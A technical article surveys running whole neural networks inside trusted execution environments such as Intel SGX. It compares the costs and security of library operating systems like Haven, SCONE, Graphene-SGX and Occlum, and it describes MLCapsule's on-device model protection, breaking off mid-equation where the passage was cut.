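# Running whole neural networks inside trusted execution environments: library operating systems, enclave runtimes and what they cost

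## What an enclave protects and why it is slow for neural networks

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and its data from the rest of the machine. It shields them even from the operating system, which can ordinarily read any program's memory, and from whoever owns and administers the computer. Disk encryption protects stored data, network encryption protects data in transit, and a TEE protects data while a program is using it. The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists Arm, Intel, AMD and Nvidia among the makers of such hardware. Much of the early work on running neural networks in TEEs used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), processor instructions that let an ordinary program set up a protected region inside itself, called an enclave.

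A neural network's trained weights may have cost its owner a great deal of money, and its inputs may be private data such as medical scans. The most direct way to protect both is whole-model shielding, which means running every layer of the network inside the TEE. Published slowdowns for this approach range from about 1.5 times to more than 50 times, and much of that range arises because teams chose different baselines.

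### Who hides what from whom

A cloud customer sends data to a server that somebody else owns. In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas describe a service that processes confidential medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption key only to software inside an enclave. The enclave holds the code that decrypts the images, the processing algorithm, and the code that encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the uploads can stay outside because it handles only encrypted files. The adversary is the cloud operator, or anyone who has broken into the operator's systems.

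*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) addresses the on-device arrangement, in which a provider puts its model on the customer's machine. The customer can work offline and keep their inputs private, because the inputs never leave the machine. Without protection, however, the customer can also copy the weights and run the model as often as they like, which undermines any business that charges per query (Google's image-recognition service then cost $1.50 per thousand queries). The adversary is now the customer, who has administrator rights and physical possession of the hardware.

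*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) hides the customer's inputs from the server but lets the server see the model. This is harmless when the cloud operator owns the model, but the design can't help a provider who needs to keep a model secret while it runs on someone else's laptop.

### Three attacks that shielding does not stop

Someone with white-box access to a model can read its weights, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that the three attacks on models relevant here all work with black-box access alone.

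In model stealing, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers, and trains a working copy on the pairs. Reverse engineering here means recovering facts about a model's design, such as its architecture, its training method or the type of nonlinear function between its layers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

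An enclave that returns predictions still answers queries, so all three attacks remain possible. Shielding does remove the white-box route, and Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) measured how much this weakens attacks in *No Privacy Left Outside*. Their attacker started from public pre-trained models and could make fewer queries than 1% of the size of the training set. The shielded model returned only a label, with no confidence score. With the weights exposed, model stealing reached 4.24 times the accuracy it had against a fully shielded model. For membership inference the ratio was 1.36, but it had less room to be large because random guessing already gets half the answers right on a balanced membership test. The paper also reports that white-box stealing usually takes a negligible number of queries, while black-box stealing takes tens of thousands.

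Hanzlik and colleagues formalize this as ML model secrecy, which guarantees that a user can learn nothing from the enclave that they couldn't also learn from an ordinary online service running the same model. Their proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signed reports and that the encryption holds. The guarantee doesn't rule out attacks that work by querying the model, because an online service is exposed to them too. To resist these attacks, the provider has to limit or inspect queries, for instance with a counter or a detector inside the enclave.

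### How SGX builds and runs an enclave

The account below follows Costan and Devadas on the original version of SGX. When the computer starts, the processor reserves a stretch of ordinary memory that contains the enclave page cache (EPC), which consists of 4 KB pages. The processor blocks all software outside the enclave from accessing the reserved memory and rejects direct transfers from peripheral devices. The operating system still assigns pages to enclaves, but the processor checks every assignment against its own ownership table and rejects any attempt to give the same page to two enclaves.

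To create an enclave, the operating system issues a creation instruction and then copies in the initial code and data page by page, while the processor hashes each page's contents, position and permissions. A final instruction ends loading and fixes the hash as the enclave's measurement. Any change to the code gives a different measurement. The operating system is untrusted and has seen everything it copied in, so a newly built enclave cannot contain secrets, and keys and private weights must be sent to it afterwards.

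Attestation makes that delivery safe. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, set out Intel's procedure:

1. The remote party, say a model provider, sends a random challenge.
2. Code in the enclave generates a fresh public key, and hashes it together with its response to the challenge.
3. A processor instruction produces a report that ties this hash to the enclave's measurement. Only other enclaves on the same machine can check the report.
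4. The quoting enclave, a special enclave for remote attestation, checks the report and signs it with a key bound to the processor, so that outsiders can check it too.
5. The provider verifies the signature, compares the measurement with that of the code it expected, and encrypts its secrets under the enclave's public key.

The secret sent this way is the key to the images in the medical example and the model's weights in the on-device arrangement.

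An enclave's contents are lost when its process ends, so any data needed later must be sealed. The enclave code calls an instruction that derives a key from a secret in the processor and the enclave's identity, then encrypts the data with that key and stores it on an ordinary disk. The developer can tie the key to the enclave's exact measurement, so that only that version of the program can open the file, or to the developer's signature, so that later versions can too. Sealing does not prove that a file is recent, so a customer could restore last week's sealed file, along with last week's count of paid queries, unless the system also keeps a counter that cannot be decreased.

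A program enters its enclave through an ECALL, a call to an entry point that the developer fixed in advance. Enclave code has only the privileges of an ordinary application and no direct access to operating-system services. To read a file, it makes an OCALL, which leaves the enclave so that untrusted code can do the reading. The enclave code must treat the result as possibly false. Interrupts and page faults also force an exit. Before the operating system takes over, the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and overwrites them with dummy values.

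Secure paging begins when an enclave needs more memory than the EPC has free. The operating system picks a page to evict, and the processor encrypts it, adds an integrity code and a version number, and writes it to ordinary memory. When enclave code next touches that page, a page fault forces an exit from the enclave. The operating system may have to evict another page to make room, and the processor then decrypts the returning page and checks its integrity and version. The version check stops the operating system from substituting an old copy. These steps bring in one 4 KB page, which holds 1,024 weights of 4 bytes each.

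The trusted computing base, everything that must be correct for the protection to hold, consists of the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. SGX's guarantees do not cover side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from timing or memory access patterns. Because of the limits of these guarantees, Costan and Devadas advised security-conscious developers against relying on SGX for remote computation.

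### VGG-16 against 93 MB

Inference, the use of a trained network, proceeds layer by layer. Each layer takes an array of numbers from the layer before, combines them with its own weights, mostly by multiplication and addition, and passes the result on. The weights stay the same for every input, but the intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew each time. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so it has few weights and large activations. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, so it has many weights and small activations.

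The image classifier VGG-16, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), became a standard test for enclave systems. It has 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones. Its roughly 138.4 million weights, at 4 bytes each, take up 528 MB (with 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte), which matches the size that the software library Keras lists. Early SGX machines set aside 128 MB for enclaves, of which 93.5 MB was usable, according to *TEE-based decentralized recommender systems* (2022). The weights alone are about 5.6 times the usable memory. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (Truong, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) puts the total, including activations and working copies, at over 1 GB.

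The weights are also spread very unevenly across the layers. By Tramèr and Boneh's count, the convolutional layers hold only 14.7 million of them, which leaves almost 124 million for the three fully connected layers. The largest of these layers takes 392 MB, or 100,352 pages, which is more than four times the usable EPC. When Truong and colleagues ran this layer unmodified in an enclave, they counted roughly 101,000 page evictions, about one for every page of weights. Each of those weights is used in only one multiplication per image, so the processor does very little arithmetic for each page it decrypts.

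On the same chip, MobileNet, a small image classifier for phones, takes 16 MB and fits easily, while ResNet-50, at 98 MB, is slightly too large. Processing several images at once can push a small network over the limit. *Privado* (2018) reports that SqueezeNet, another compact classifier, passed 90 MB at a batch size of three. Newer server processors have largely removed this limit, with enclaves of up to 512 GB according to *Seculator* (2022), although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) still names EPC size as a significant influence on overhead.

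### Where the time goes

Six costs recur in the literature.

- Enclave crossings take time on every ECALL and OCALL, and the program must copy data across the boundary. *CrypTFlow* (2019) describes the trade-off: large arguments copy slowly, while small ones mean more calls.
- Secure paging adds a fault, an exit, encryption and checking whenever the code touches a page outside the EPC. For models above 90 MB, *Privado* attributes most of the overhead to page faults.
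- Memory encryption applies even to pages that never leave the EPC. The processor stores them in encrypted form in the memory chips, and decrypts and verifies the data each time it fetches some.
- Decryption of weights is unavoidable, because private weights reach the enclave in encrypted form, from a sealed file or through paging. In a large fully connected layer this can take far longer than the layer's own arithmetic.
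- Missing system services make it hard to reuse existing software. An enclave cannot open a file, talk to a device driver or create a thread, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote a small library of their own in place of a framework such as TensorFlow and ran it on one thread. (The hardware does allow several threads in one enclave, but the developer must reserve a slot for each, and the program outside has to start them.)
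- There is no accelerator. A GPU lies outside the protected memory, so a fully shielded network on SGX runs on the CPU alone.

Better software can reduce enclave crossings, paging and the volume of weights to decrypt, and it can supply some of the missing services. Memory encryption and the lack of a GPU are properties of the hardware, so software cannot change them.

### Slower than what?

An overhead factor is the protected running time divided by the running time of an unprotected baseline. In 2018 two teams published such figures for MobileNet, both using an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor. Hanzlik and colleagues measured 427 milliseconds with their enclave layers and 197 with standard layers on the same CPU, a factor of 2.16. Tramèr and Boneh measured 16 images per second in the enclave and 900 on an Nvidia Titan XP graphics card, a factor of 56. The two factors are compatible because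 they use different baselines. The first is the slowdown from protecting a computation that would have run on that CPU anyway, while the second is the slowdown from moving a computation from a GPU into the enclave.

Neural networks run much more slowly on a CPU than on a GPU even without an enclave. Keras lists 69.5 milliseconds per inference step for VGG-16 on a CPU and 4.2 on a GPU, a ratio of about 16. According to a copy of the documentation on CoCalc, the CPU was a 92-core AMD server processor and the GPU an Nvidia A100. A single thread on a desktop chip would presumably be much slower. An enclave's slowdown relative to a GPU is therefore the product of two ratios, enclave to plain CPU and plain CPU to GPU, and only the first measures the overhead of SGX.

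A low overhead factor may reflect a slow baseline rather than an efficient enclave, even when both versions run on the same CPU. Hanzlik and colleagues timed a fully connected layer with a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix. Without compiler optimisation, it took 128 milliseconds in the enclave and 41 outside, a factor of 3.1. With optimisation, the times fell to 97 and 4.6 milliseconds, a factor of 21. The factor rose because optimisation sped up the baseline much more than the enclave version. Their unprotected MobileNet, at 197 milliseconds, was also slower than Tramèr and Boneh's version inside an enclave, which took about 62 milliseconds per image (16 images per second).

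The slowdown also depends on the size of the enclave. Truong and colleagues ran unmodified VGG-16 code inside and outside enclaves on the same cloud machines. The enclave slowed the code by a factor of 26.7 with 28 MB of secure memory and one virtual core, but by a factor of 5.4 with 168 MB and eight virtual cores.

Papers tend to omit these details when they cite a slowdown. Zhang and colleagues cite *Slalom* for a slowdown of about 50 times when a TEE shields a whole model, and attribute it to the TEE's limited computation speed. But *Slalom* compared one CPU thread with a high-end GPU. Judging by the MobileNet figures above, most of that slowdown comes from running the network on a CPU instead of a GPU, and would occur with or without an enclave.

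## 2014 to 2020: library operating systems and Occlum

Intel's development kit for SGX is designed for programs split into a part that runs inside the enclave and a part that runs outside. Code inside the enclave cannot make system calls, the requests a program sends to the operating system to open a file, start a thread or send data over a network. A new program that only protects a key can be written to avoid system calls inside the enclave. An existing program usually can't be adapted this way, because its own code and its libraries make system calls throughout. A team that wants to run PyTorch or TensorFlow unmodified, instead of writing a replacement as Tramèr and Boneh did, needs software inside the enclave that handles these calls.

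A library operating system packages operating-system functions as a library, which sits in the enclave next to the program and handles most system calls there. Microsoft Research built the first one for SGX, Haven, in 2014. SCONE followed in 2016, Graphene-SGX in 2017 and Occlum in 2020. SCONE is strictly a thinner layer than a library operating system, but it serves the same purpose. The papers that introduced these systems report tests on databases, web servers, compilers and statistical software, but none on a neural network. Their measurements still show which enclave overheads better system software can reduce.

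### How a program in an enclave opens a file

On ordinary Linux, a request to open a file goes to the kernel. Tsai, Porter and Vij, in *Graphene-SGX*, describe what happens in an enclave instead. Before running the program, the user signs a manifest, which lists the files the program may use and gives a hash for each file it must be able to trust. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.) When the program first opens a trusted file:

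1. The program's request reaches the library operating system as an ordinary function call, without leaving the enclave.
2. The library operating system makes a call out of the enclave, asking the host to map the file into unprotected memory.
3. It copies the contents into the enclave, divides them into 64 KB chunks and builds a tree of the chunks' hashes.
4. It compares the hash of the whole file with the one in the manifest, and refuses to open the file if they differ.
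5. It keeps the tree but not the file. When the program later reads part of the file, the library operating system fetches the relevant chunks again and checks them against the tree.

All this makes opening a file much slower. Tsai and colleagues measured 383 microseconds for a 64 KB file and 21 milliseconds for a 4 MB file. Linux took 0.85 microseconds whatever the size, because it doesn't read a file to open it. If the time keeps growing in proportion to file size, checking VGG-16's 528 MB of weights would take a little under three seconds, once at server start-up. The hash only detects changes to the weights, so an owner who wants to keep them secret must also encrypt them.

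Graphene-SGX handles some system calls entirely inside the enclave and reduces the rest to 28 kinds of call to the host. These cover work that only the host can do, such as reading the disk, sending network data, creating enclaves and threads, and putting a thread to sleep. A malicious host can return a false result to any of these calls. For instance, when the program requests new memory, the host could return the address of memory already in use, so that the program overwrites its own data. Security researchers call this an Iago attack.

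The library operating system therefore has to check the host's responses. Tsai and colleagues class 18 of the 28 calls as safe, because the enclave can easily check the response, and six as benign, because the enclave can compensate for a bad response or reject it. Two let the host stall the program, which is outside SGX's guarantees. The last two return file details and directory listings, and Graphene-SGX did not protect these against false responses.

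### Haven, SCONE and Graphene-SGX

Baumann, Peinado and Hunt's *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* presented a system that ran unmodified Windows programs. Haven put a version of Windows 8, repackaged as a library, in the enclave with a shield module beneath it. The shield made only 22 kinds of call to the host and checked each result. It rejected reads that returned more bytes than requested and error codes that the call could not produce. It also kept the program's files in an encrypted disk image, so the host could not read their contents or names.

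SGX processors were not yet available, so Baumann and colleagues developed Haven on Intel's emulator and estimated its speed on an ordinary laptop chip. They added delays for the SGX instructions, and separately slowed the memory to imitate encryption. They estimated that Haven would run a database and a web server 31 to 54% slower than an ordinary virtual machine, assuming each SGX instruction took at least 10,000 processor cycles. They also assumed that the EPC would hold everything the program was actively using. VGG-16 was far too large for the EPC of early SGX machines, so the estimate excludes the delay from moving data in and out of the EPC, which would have been one of the largest slowdowns for such a network.

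*SCONE*, by Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, puts much less in the enclave. It supplies a modified C library, the layer through which most Linux programs make system calls, and developers recompile their programs against it. The calls still go to the host's kernel, but SCONE encrypts files and network traffic before they leave the enclave and checks what comes back. It does not support fork, the call a Linux program uses to copy itself.

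SCONE gained speed mainly by avoiding enclave crossings. When a program makes a system call, SCONE writes the request to a queue in unprotected memory, and a thread outside the enclave executes it while the thread inside switches to other work instead of leaving. On the data store Redis, Arnautov and colleagues measured 189,000 operations per second without an enclave, 116,000 with the queues, and 40,000 when each call left the enclave. Across their main server tests, SCONE reached 0.6 to 1.2 times native throughput.

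A neural network makes few system calls once its weights are in memory, so it gains less from the queues than Redis does. Another of their tests, of memory access, is more relevant. Compared with the same code outside an enclave, reading memory in order was no slower while the data fitted in the EPC, and took about twice as long beyond that. Random access was up to 12 times slower within the EPC and about a thousand times slower beyond it. Since a layer can read its weights largely in order, its slowdown should be near the low end of this range. The much larger slowdowns that Truong and colleagues reported for unmodified VGG-16 suggest that real code does considerably worse. SCONE later served as a base for running TensorFlow in enclaves.

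Graphene-SGX, whose successor is called Gramine, runs unmodified Linux programs, including those that load shared libraries at startup. Tsai and colleagues claimed that overheads relative to ordinary Linux ranged from none to less than 2 times for most single-process programs. At peak load, the web server Lighttpd performed roughly as well as it did on Linux, while NGINX, another web server, had 1.5 times lower peak throughput.

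Of the Graphene-SGX tests, those using the statistical language R are the most similar to running a neural network. They included 15 processor-intensive calculations, such as matrix operations, and most took less than twice as long as on Linux. The exceptions allocated and freed a lot of memory. Graphene without SGX was as fast as Linux on all 15, so the enclave caused the slowdown, not the library operating system. A network that runs slowly in Graphene-SGX would therefore probably run slowly in any enclave on the same chip.

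Programs that start other programs did far worse, because Graphene-SGX gives each process its own enclave. Compiling a file of 5,000 lines took 4.1 seconds, 3.0 of them spent creating enclaves, compared with 0.2 seconds on Linux. A file of 500,000 lines took 53.1 seconds, 3.1 times as long as the 17.2 seconds on Linux. Tsai and colleagues report this as 2.1 times slower because they count only the added time.

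| System | What the developer must do | Trusted code added | Several processes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haven | Package the program in an encrypted disk image | Millions of lines | Only within one address space | 31–54% slower than a virtual machine, with simulated SGX costs |
| SCONE | Recompile, without fork | About 187,000 lines, including the C library | No | 0.6–1.2 times native throughput |
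| Graphene-SGX | Write and sign a manifest | About 56,000 lines, plus 1.29 million for the C library | Yes, one enclave each | From none to under 2 times Linux for most single-process programs |

### The dispute over trusted code

All code in an enclave can read the enclave's secrets, so a bug anywhere in that code may expose them. Arnautov and colleagues objected that library operating systems add to this trusted code and slow programs down. They built a simple library operating system from existing Linux components and ran Redis, NGINX and SQLite on it, without SGX. Compared with the same programs on ordinary Linux, the trusted code was about five times as large, responses took about four times as long, and throughput fell by half. They acknowledged that they had not optimised the system.

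Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation*, and give the Heartbleed bug as an example of the danger. Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory, and an enclave that included the library would have had the same flaw.

Baumann and colleagues had already replied that they aimed to give customers as much reason to trust a rented server as one in their own data centre, not to minimise trusted code. Haven's trusted code is large, but the customer chooses it, can inspect it and decides when to update it. Haven also protects against two threats that small code alone does not address: a cloud employee with administrator rights and a government that subpoenas the cloud company.

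Tsai and colleagues disputed the numbers. They counted 34,000 lines of code for their library operating system and 22,000 for the layer that checks the host's responses, compared with 99,000 for the equivalent part of SCONE. Most of Graphene-SGX's code is glibc, the standard Linux C library, which has 1.29 million lines. SCONE uses a C library of 88,000 lines, which Graphene-SGX could in principle use too. They also cited a study by Tsai, Porter and a colleague that linked code size to reported vulnerabilities only when programs differed in size by a factor of ten or more.

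The defenders have the better evidence on speed. The fourfold delay came from one unoptimised prototype running servers, while the R tests found no measurable slowdown from Graphene itself. Their own measure of code size supports them only partly. With glibc included, Graphene-SGX has about seven times as much trusted code as SCONE, which is close to the factor of ten, and Haven's millions of lines are well above it. However, a larger library operating system can expose fewer kinds of call to a hostile host. Haven needs 22, whereas Linux has more than 300 system calls.

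The choice of supporting system matters less for a neural network than for a small program that guards a key, because a framework such as PyTorch adds a lot of its own code to the enclave whichever system is used. All of that code can read the weights.

### Occlum's case for a single enclave

Graphene-SGX is slow because it runs each process in its own enclave, according to Shen, Tian and colleagues (2020) in *Occlum*. To start a process, the system must build a new enclave and hash its contents, have the parent and new enclaves attest to each other, and copy the parent's state across in encrypted form. The processes can then exchange data only by encrypting it and passing it through unprotected memory. Each enclave also has its own copy of the library operating system, and it is hard to keep shared files consistent when any copy may change them. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is why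 Graphene-SGX had no writable encrypted file system.

Occlum runs all the processes in one enclave with one library operating system, so starting a process requires no new enclave, and processes exchange data by copying it. Haven had also let several programs share an enclave, but nothing stopped one from reading or overwriting another. Shen and colleagues wanted Occlum to contain an attacker who controls both the host and one of the processes in the enclave.

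An ordinary operating system separates processes with page tables, which determine what memory each process can access. Under SGX, the untrusted host controls the page tables, so Occlum cannot rely on them. Instead, it uses software fault isolation, in which a modified compiler adds checks to the program's machine code.

Occlum checks memory accesses with Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), a processor feature with four registers that each hold a lower and an upper bound. Occlum sets one register to the bounds of the process's data region. Before each memory access that might be unsafe, the compiler inserts two instructions that compare the address with these bounds, and the program stops if the address is outside them.

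A compromised process could jump past a check to the instruction it guards. To prevent this, the compiler places a label at every legitimate destination of a computed jump, which is a jump whose target is known only when the program runs. The label is an eight-byte instruction that does nothing, and four of those bytes hold the process's number. The compiler also adds code before each computed jump to confirm that the destination carries the right label. It replaces return instructions with checked jumps as well, because an attacker who overwrites a return address could otherwise send the program anywhere.

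Checking every memory access would slow programs down, so Occlum leaves an unmapped gap of 4 KB on either side of each data region. An access just outside the region hits a gap and causes a fault, so it needs no check. In a loop that moves through an array in small steps, the compiler can therefore check once before the loop instead of on every pass. Neural-network layers consist largely of such loops, so they might benefit more than most programs, though Shen and colleagues did not test this.

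### The verifier, spawn and encrypted files

The compiler that inserts the checks is built on LLVM, which has millions of lines of code, and a mistake in it could leave a gap in the isolation. Occlum keeps the compiler out of the trusted computing base by adding a separate verifier of about 2,000 lines, which examines the finished program in four stages:

1. It finds every instruction the program could reach. It starts from all the labels and follows the code forward, including every jump with a fixed destination.
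2. It rejects instructions that a normal program has no need for and that could defeat the isolation, such as those that leave the enclave or change the MPX bounds.
3. It confirms that a label check guards each computed jump, and rejects any ordinary return instruction.
4. It confirms that each memory access stays within the data region or the gaps beside it.

Shen and colleagues prove that a program passing all four stages cannot reach memory or jump to code outside its own regions, except through the library operating system's entry point. Occlum loads only programs that the verifier has signed. The proof covers the design, so users still have to trust the code of the verifier and the library operating system. The library operating system has about 15,000 lines, mostly in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

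Sharing one enclave between processes makes Occlum less compatible with existing programs. Fork gives the child process a copy of the parent's memory at the same addresses, which is impossible when both occupy a single address space. Occlum instead offers spawn, which starts a named program as a new process. The command shell Fish already started programs this way and needed no changes, while the compiler GCC needed about 50 changed lines and Lighttpd about 150.

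Since all processes share one library operating system, Occlum can give them one writable encrypted file system. The file system encrypts directories and file metadata as well as contents, and programs can use it without modification. Occlum does not encrypt network traffic, so programs must encrypt any traffic that needs protection.

### What Occlum's measurements mean for neural networks

Shen and colleagues compared Occlum with Linux and Graphene-SGX on a two-core desktop machine. Their best-known result is process creation time, which depends heavily on program size.

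| Program | Size | Linux | Occlum | Graphene-SGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello World" | 14 KB | about 170 microseconds | 97 microseconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Busybox, a set of command-line tools | 400 KB | about 170 microseconds | 1.7 milliseconds | 0.69 seconds |
| Part of the GCC compiler | 14 MB | about 170 microseconds | 63 milliseconds | 0.89 seconds |

Occlum starts the smallest program about 6,600 times faster than Graphene-SGX, but it starts the largest, which is 14 MB, only about 14 times faster. Occlum has to load the whole program into the enclave before running it, while Linux loads each part when it is first used, so Occlum takes about 370 times as long as Linux to start the 14 MB program.

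Whole applications show a similar pattern. A Fish script that runs a series of small tools took 1.4 milliseconds on Linux, 19.5 milliseconds on Occlum (13.9 times as long) and 9.5 seconds on Graphene-SGX (nearly 500 times as long as on Occlum). With Lighttpd, which starts its processes once and then serves requests, the two enclave systems had almost the same peak throughput, 9% and 10% below Linux's.

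Inference resembles Lighttpd more than the Fish script. A server starts one process, loads the weights and then answers queries for hours, so fast process creation hardly helps. The isolation checks matter more. They slowed the SPECint2006 benchmark programs by 36.6% on average, not counting the overhead of SGX itself, and checks on memory reads accounted for 25.5 percentage points of that. The figure is only a rough guide, because SPECint2006 consists of integer programs and neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic.

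The encrypted file system had an average overhead of 39% on reads and 18% on writes compared with Linux's standard unencrypted one. The read overhead would hardly matter for a server that reads its weights once. If the weights didn't fit in the enclave and the server had to read them again for every query, the overhead would apply each time.

Shen and colleagues did not run a neural network on Occlum. The 2020 version loaded only statically linked programs, which contain all their libraries in a single file. Python frameworks such as PyTorch load many shared libraries as they run, so they could not have run on it without changes.

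### Occlum since 2020

Occlum removed that limit. Its documentation, Occlum (2023), describes three ways to use it for machine learning: training with unmodified PyTorch across several enclaves, large-scale data analysis with Apache Spark and Intel's BigDL software, and running large language models on the CPU with BigDL-LLM, a library that speeds them up. The documentation does not report how much Occlum slows down PyTorch or the language models. The PyTorch example, which uses a dataset of small clothing images, omits data encryption and key delivery, so users who need secrecy have to add both.

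By 2023, Occlum had dropped its original method of isolating processes from one another. The 2023 version accepts programs from a standard compiler if they avoid fork, can load at any address and use Occlum's versions of the C library. Such programs contain none of the checks that the 2020 verifier required. In place of MPX, Occlum offers protection keys, a processor feature that labels each page of memory with one of 16 numbers and lets a program switch off its own access to pages with a given number. Occlum uses the keys to separate the library operating system from the programs above it, but not to separate those programs from one another. The keys are optional, and the standard configuration file turns them off. According to the documentation, all programs in an Occlum enclave are "in the same security zone".

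Even with the keys on, the protection is weaker than in the 2020 design because the labels are stored in the page tables, which the untrusted host controls. Gu and colleagues exploited this on a real machine. A compromised component inside the enclave tries to read a forbidden page and causes a fault, the host changes the page's label, and the component then reads the page. Gu and colleagues propose changing the processor to check the labels, and estimate that Occlum with this hardware would run 1.49 times as fast on processor-heavy work as it did with software checks. On existing chips, the keys are mainly useful for catching bugs, and Occlum's documentation recommends them to developers for that purpose.

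The change matters little for a single model in a single process, because the 2020 checks kept processes apart but never protected weights from a flaw in the framework using them. It matters more to someone who runs several programs in one enclave and trusts some less than others.

Later work on Occlum focused on speed. In a 2021 talk reported in Edgeless Systems' *Spotlight*, Hongliang Tian, Occlum's architect at Ant Group, presented a redesign that avoids enclave crossings by queuing input and output, much as SCONE had done. According to Occlum's README, version 0.30.0 made it possible to add memory to a running enclave, which shortens loading.

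The evidence on whether anyone still maintains Occlum is mixed. Ant Group gave the project to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium in 2021, according to BestHub's *Occlum v1.0*. The Linux Foundation's *Occlum* page now lists it as archived, with the status "Emeritus", but the code repository remains open and the README still describes the project as actively developed. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the code on 29 October 2025 and 262 open issues, and a mirror of Occlum's GitHub page shows an update on 5 February 2026. Somebody was evidently still working on the code in early 2026, but a team that adopts Occlum now should be prepared to fix problems without much help.

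## 2018: MLCapsule and model protection on the customer's machine

Hanzlik and colleagues designed MLCapsule to run a trained model on a customer's computer without letting the customer copy it. They adapted the small C++ library that Tramèr and Boneh had written for *Slalom* rather than using a library operating system.

The aim is to keep the customer's data on their own machine while giving the provider the control it would have over a model on its own server, including payment per query. MLCapsule treats the architecture as public, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Only the weights and biases are secret. (A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each of its sums.)

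The design works on any hardware that offers isolation, sealing and attestation. Hanzlik and colleagues chose SGX for the prototype because it was available and they expected every PC with an Intel processor to have it eventually. But Intel has since deprecated SGX on desktop processors, as Briongos, Karame and colleagues note in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), so a provider could no longer count on new consumer machines to support the prototype.

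### Setup, inference and payment

Setup happens once and needs a network connection:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's code from the provider, plus an ordinary program, the service app, that starts the enclave and passes data to it. The customer can also write the service app or get it from someone they trust.
2. The customer reads the enclave's code, if they wish, to check that it does not send their inputs anywhere.
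3. The enclave starts, and after attestation the provider sends it the weights, encrypted under the enclave's public key.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and seals them, and the service app stores the sealed data on disk.

From then on the customer can work offline. For each query, the service app restores the enclave and passes it the sealed weights and the customer's input. The enclave first determines whether to answer. If so, it decrypts the weights, runs the network and returns the prediction, then seals its updated state for the service app to store.

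During setup, the provider sets a maximum number of queries. The enclave counts each prediction and returns an error once the count passes the maximum. Customers therefore have to buy queries in blocks, as they did with Google's image-recognition service, which sold them by the thousand.

Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a way to sell queries one at a time. The customer sends the provider a hash of the input, the provider signs it, and the enclave answers only if the signed hash matches the input. The provider sees only the hash, which hides an input such as a photograph well. But if there are few possible inputs, such as the answers to a short form, the provider could hash all of them and find the match.

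### The secrecy game

ML model secrecy is Hanzlik and colleagues' guarantee that the enclave reveals no more than an online service would. They define it through a game between an adversary, who plays the customer, and a challenger, who plays everyone else.

The challenger trains a model and shows the adversary its architecture. The adversary requests a copy, and the challenger runs one of two versions of the game. In the real version, the adversary receives the encrypted weights, and the enclave answers queries. In the simulated version, a program called the simulator makes up the encrypted data without knowing the weights, and queries go straight to the model, as they would on a server. The adversary sends as many inputs as they like, then guesses which version they are in by outputting 0 or 1.

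MLCapsule has ML model secrecy if some simulator makes the two versions practically indistinguishable. Formally, for every adversary with realistic computing power, the probability of outputting 1 must differ by only a negligible amount between the versions. A negligible amount shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer.

The proof starts with the real version and turns it into the simulated one by small changes, none of which the adversary can detect:

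1. The challenger stops the game if the adversary presents a valid attestation without having run the genuine enclave program. This would require a forged attestation, so it almost never happens.
2. The challenger answers queries with the model itself instead of the enclave. The answers stay the same because the enclave computes the same function.
3. The challenger replaces the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. An adversary who noticed the difference could break the encryption scheme.

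The third change relies on the first, which confines the private key to the enclave, and on the second, which removes the need to decrypt the real weights to answer a query. After the third change, the answers to the adversary's own queries are the only information they hold that depends on the weights, which makes this the simulated version.

The proof is sound, but it describes a simpler system than a provider would sell. The game has no counter or query limit, so the proof does not cover pay-per-query. It also assumes that the hardware leaks nothing. Hanzlik and colleagues say that side channels such as timing fall outside the proof, and they advise programmers to write code whose memory accesses and branches do not depend on secret data. They also warned readers not to use the SGX processors available at the time, after the Foreshadow attack of 2018 had extracted secrets from enclaves.

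### Sealed layers and 2 MB chunks

In the proof, the enclave is a single program that takes an input and returns a final answer, but the prototype runs the network one layer at a time. Each MLCapsule layer wraps a standard layer from the C++ library in a function that the service app calls with an ECALL. The function allocates memory, copies the layer's sealed weights into the enclave, decrypts them, performs the layer's usual computation and frees the memory. A developer can chain these layers into a whole network, and the enclave needs to hold only one layer's weights at a time.

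A single layer could still be too large for the enclave's memory. In a fully connected layer, a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix takes 64 MB. The enclave needed another 64 MB for the sealed copy, because sealed data must be inside the enclave to be decrypted. The total of 128 MB exceeded the 90 MB available, and the layer took about a second to run. Hanzlik and colleagues then sealed the weights in 2 MB chunks, so the enclave could copy and decrypt one chunk at a time. This needed only about 4 MB beyond the matrix itself and cut the time to 97 milliseconds.

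Hanzlik and colleagues used chunks only for layers with more than 48 MB of weights. In VGG-16, these are the first two fully connected layers, whose matrices take up 392 MB and 64 MB. The 392 MB matrix exceeds the enclave's memory no matter how the provider divides the sealed copy, and they do not explain how they ran that layer.

Running layers separately also weakens the secrecy claim. Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, a rival design that puts only a network's last layers in the enclave, point out that the input and output of every MLCapsule layer cross the enclave boundary. A customer can therefore attack the layers one by one. Schlögl and Böhme did not work out such an attack, but for a fully connected layer the algebra is short. The layer computes

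y = Wx + b,

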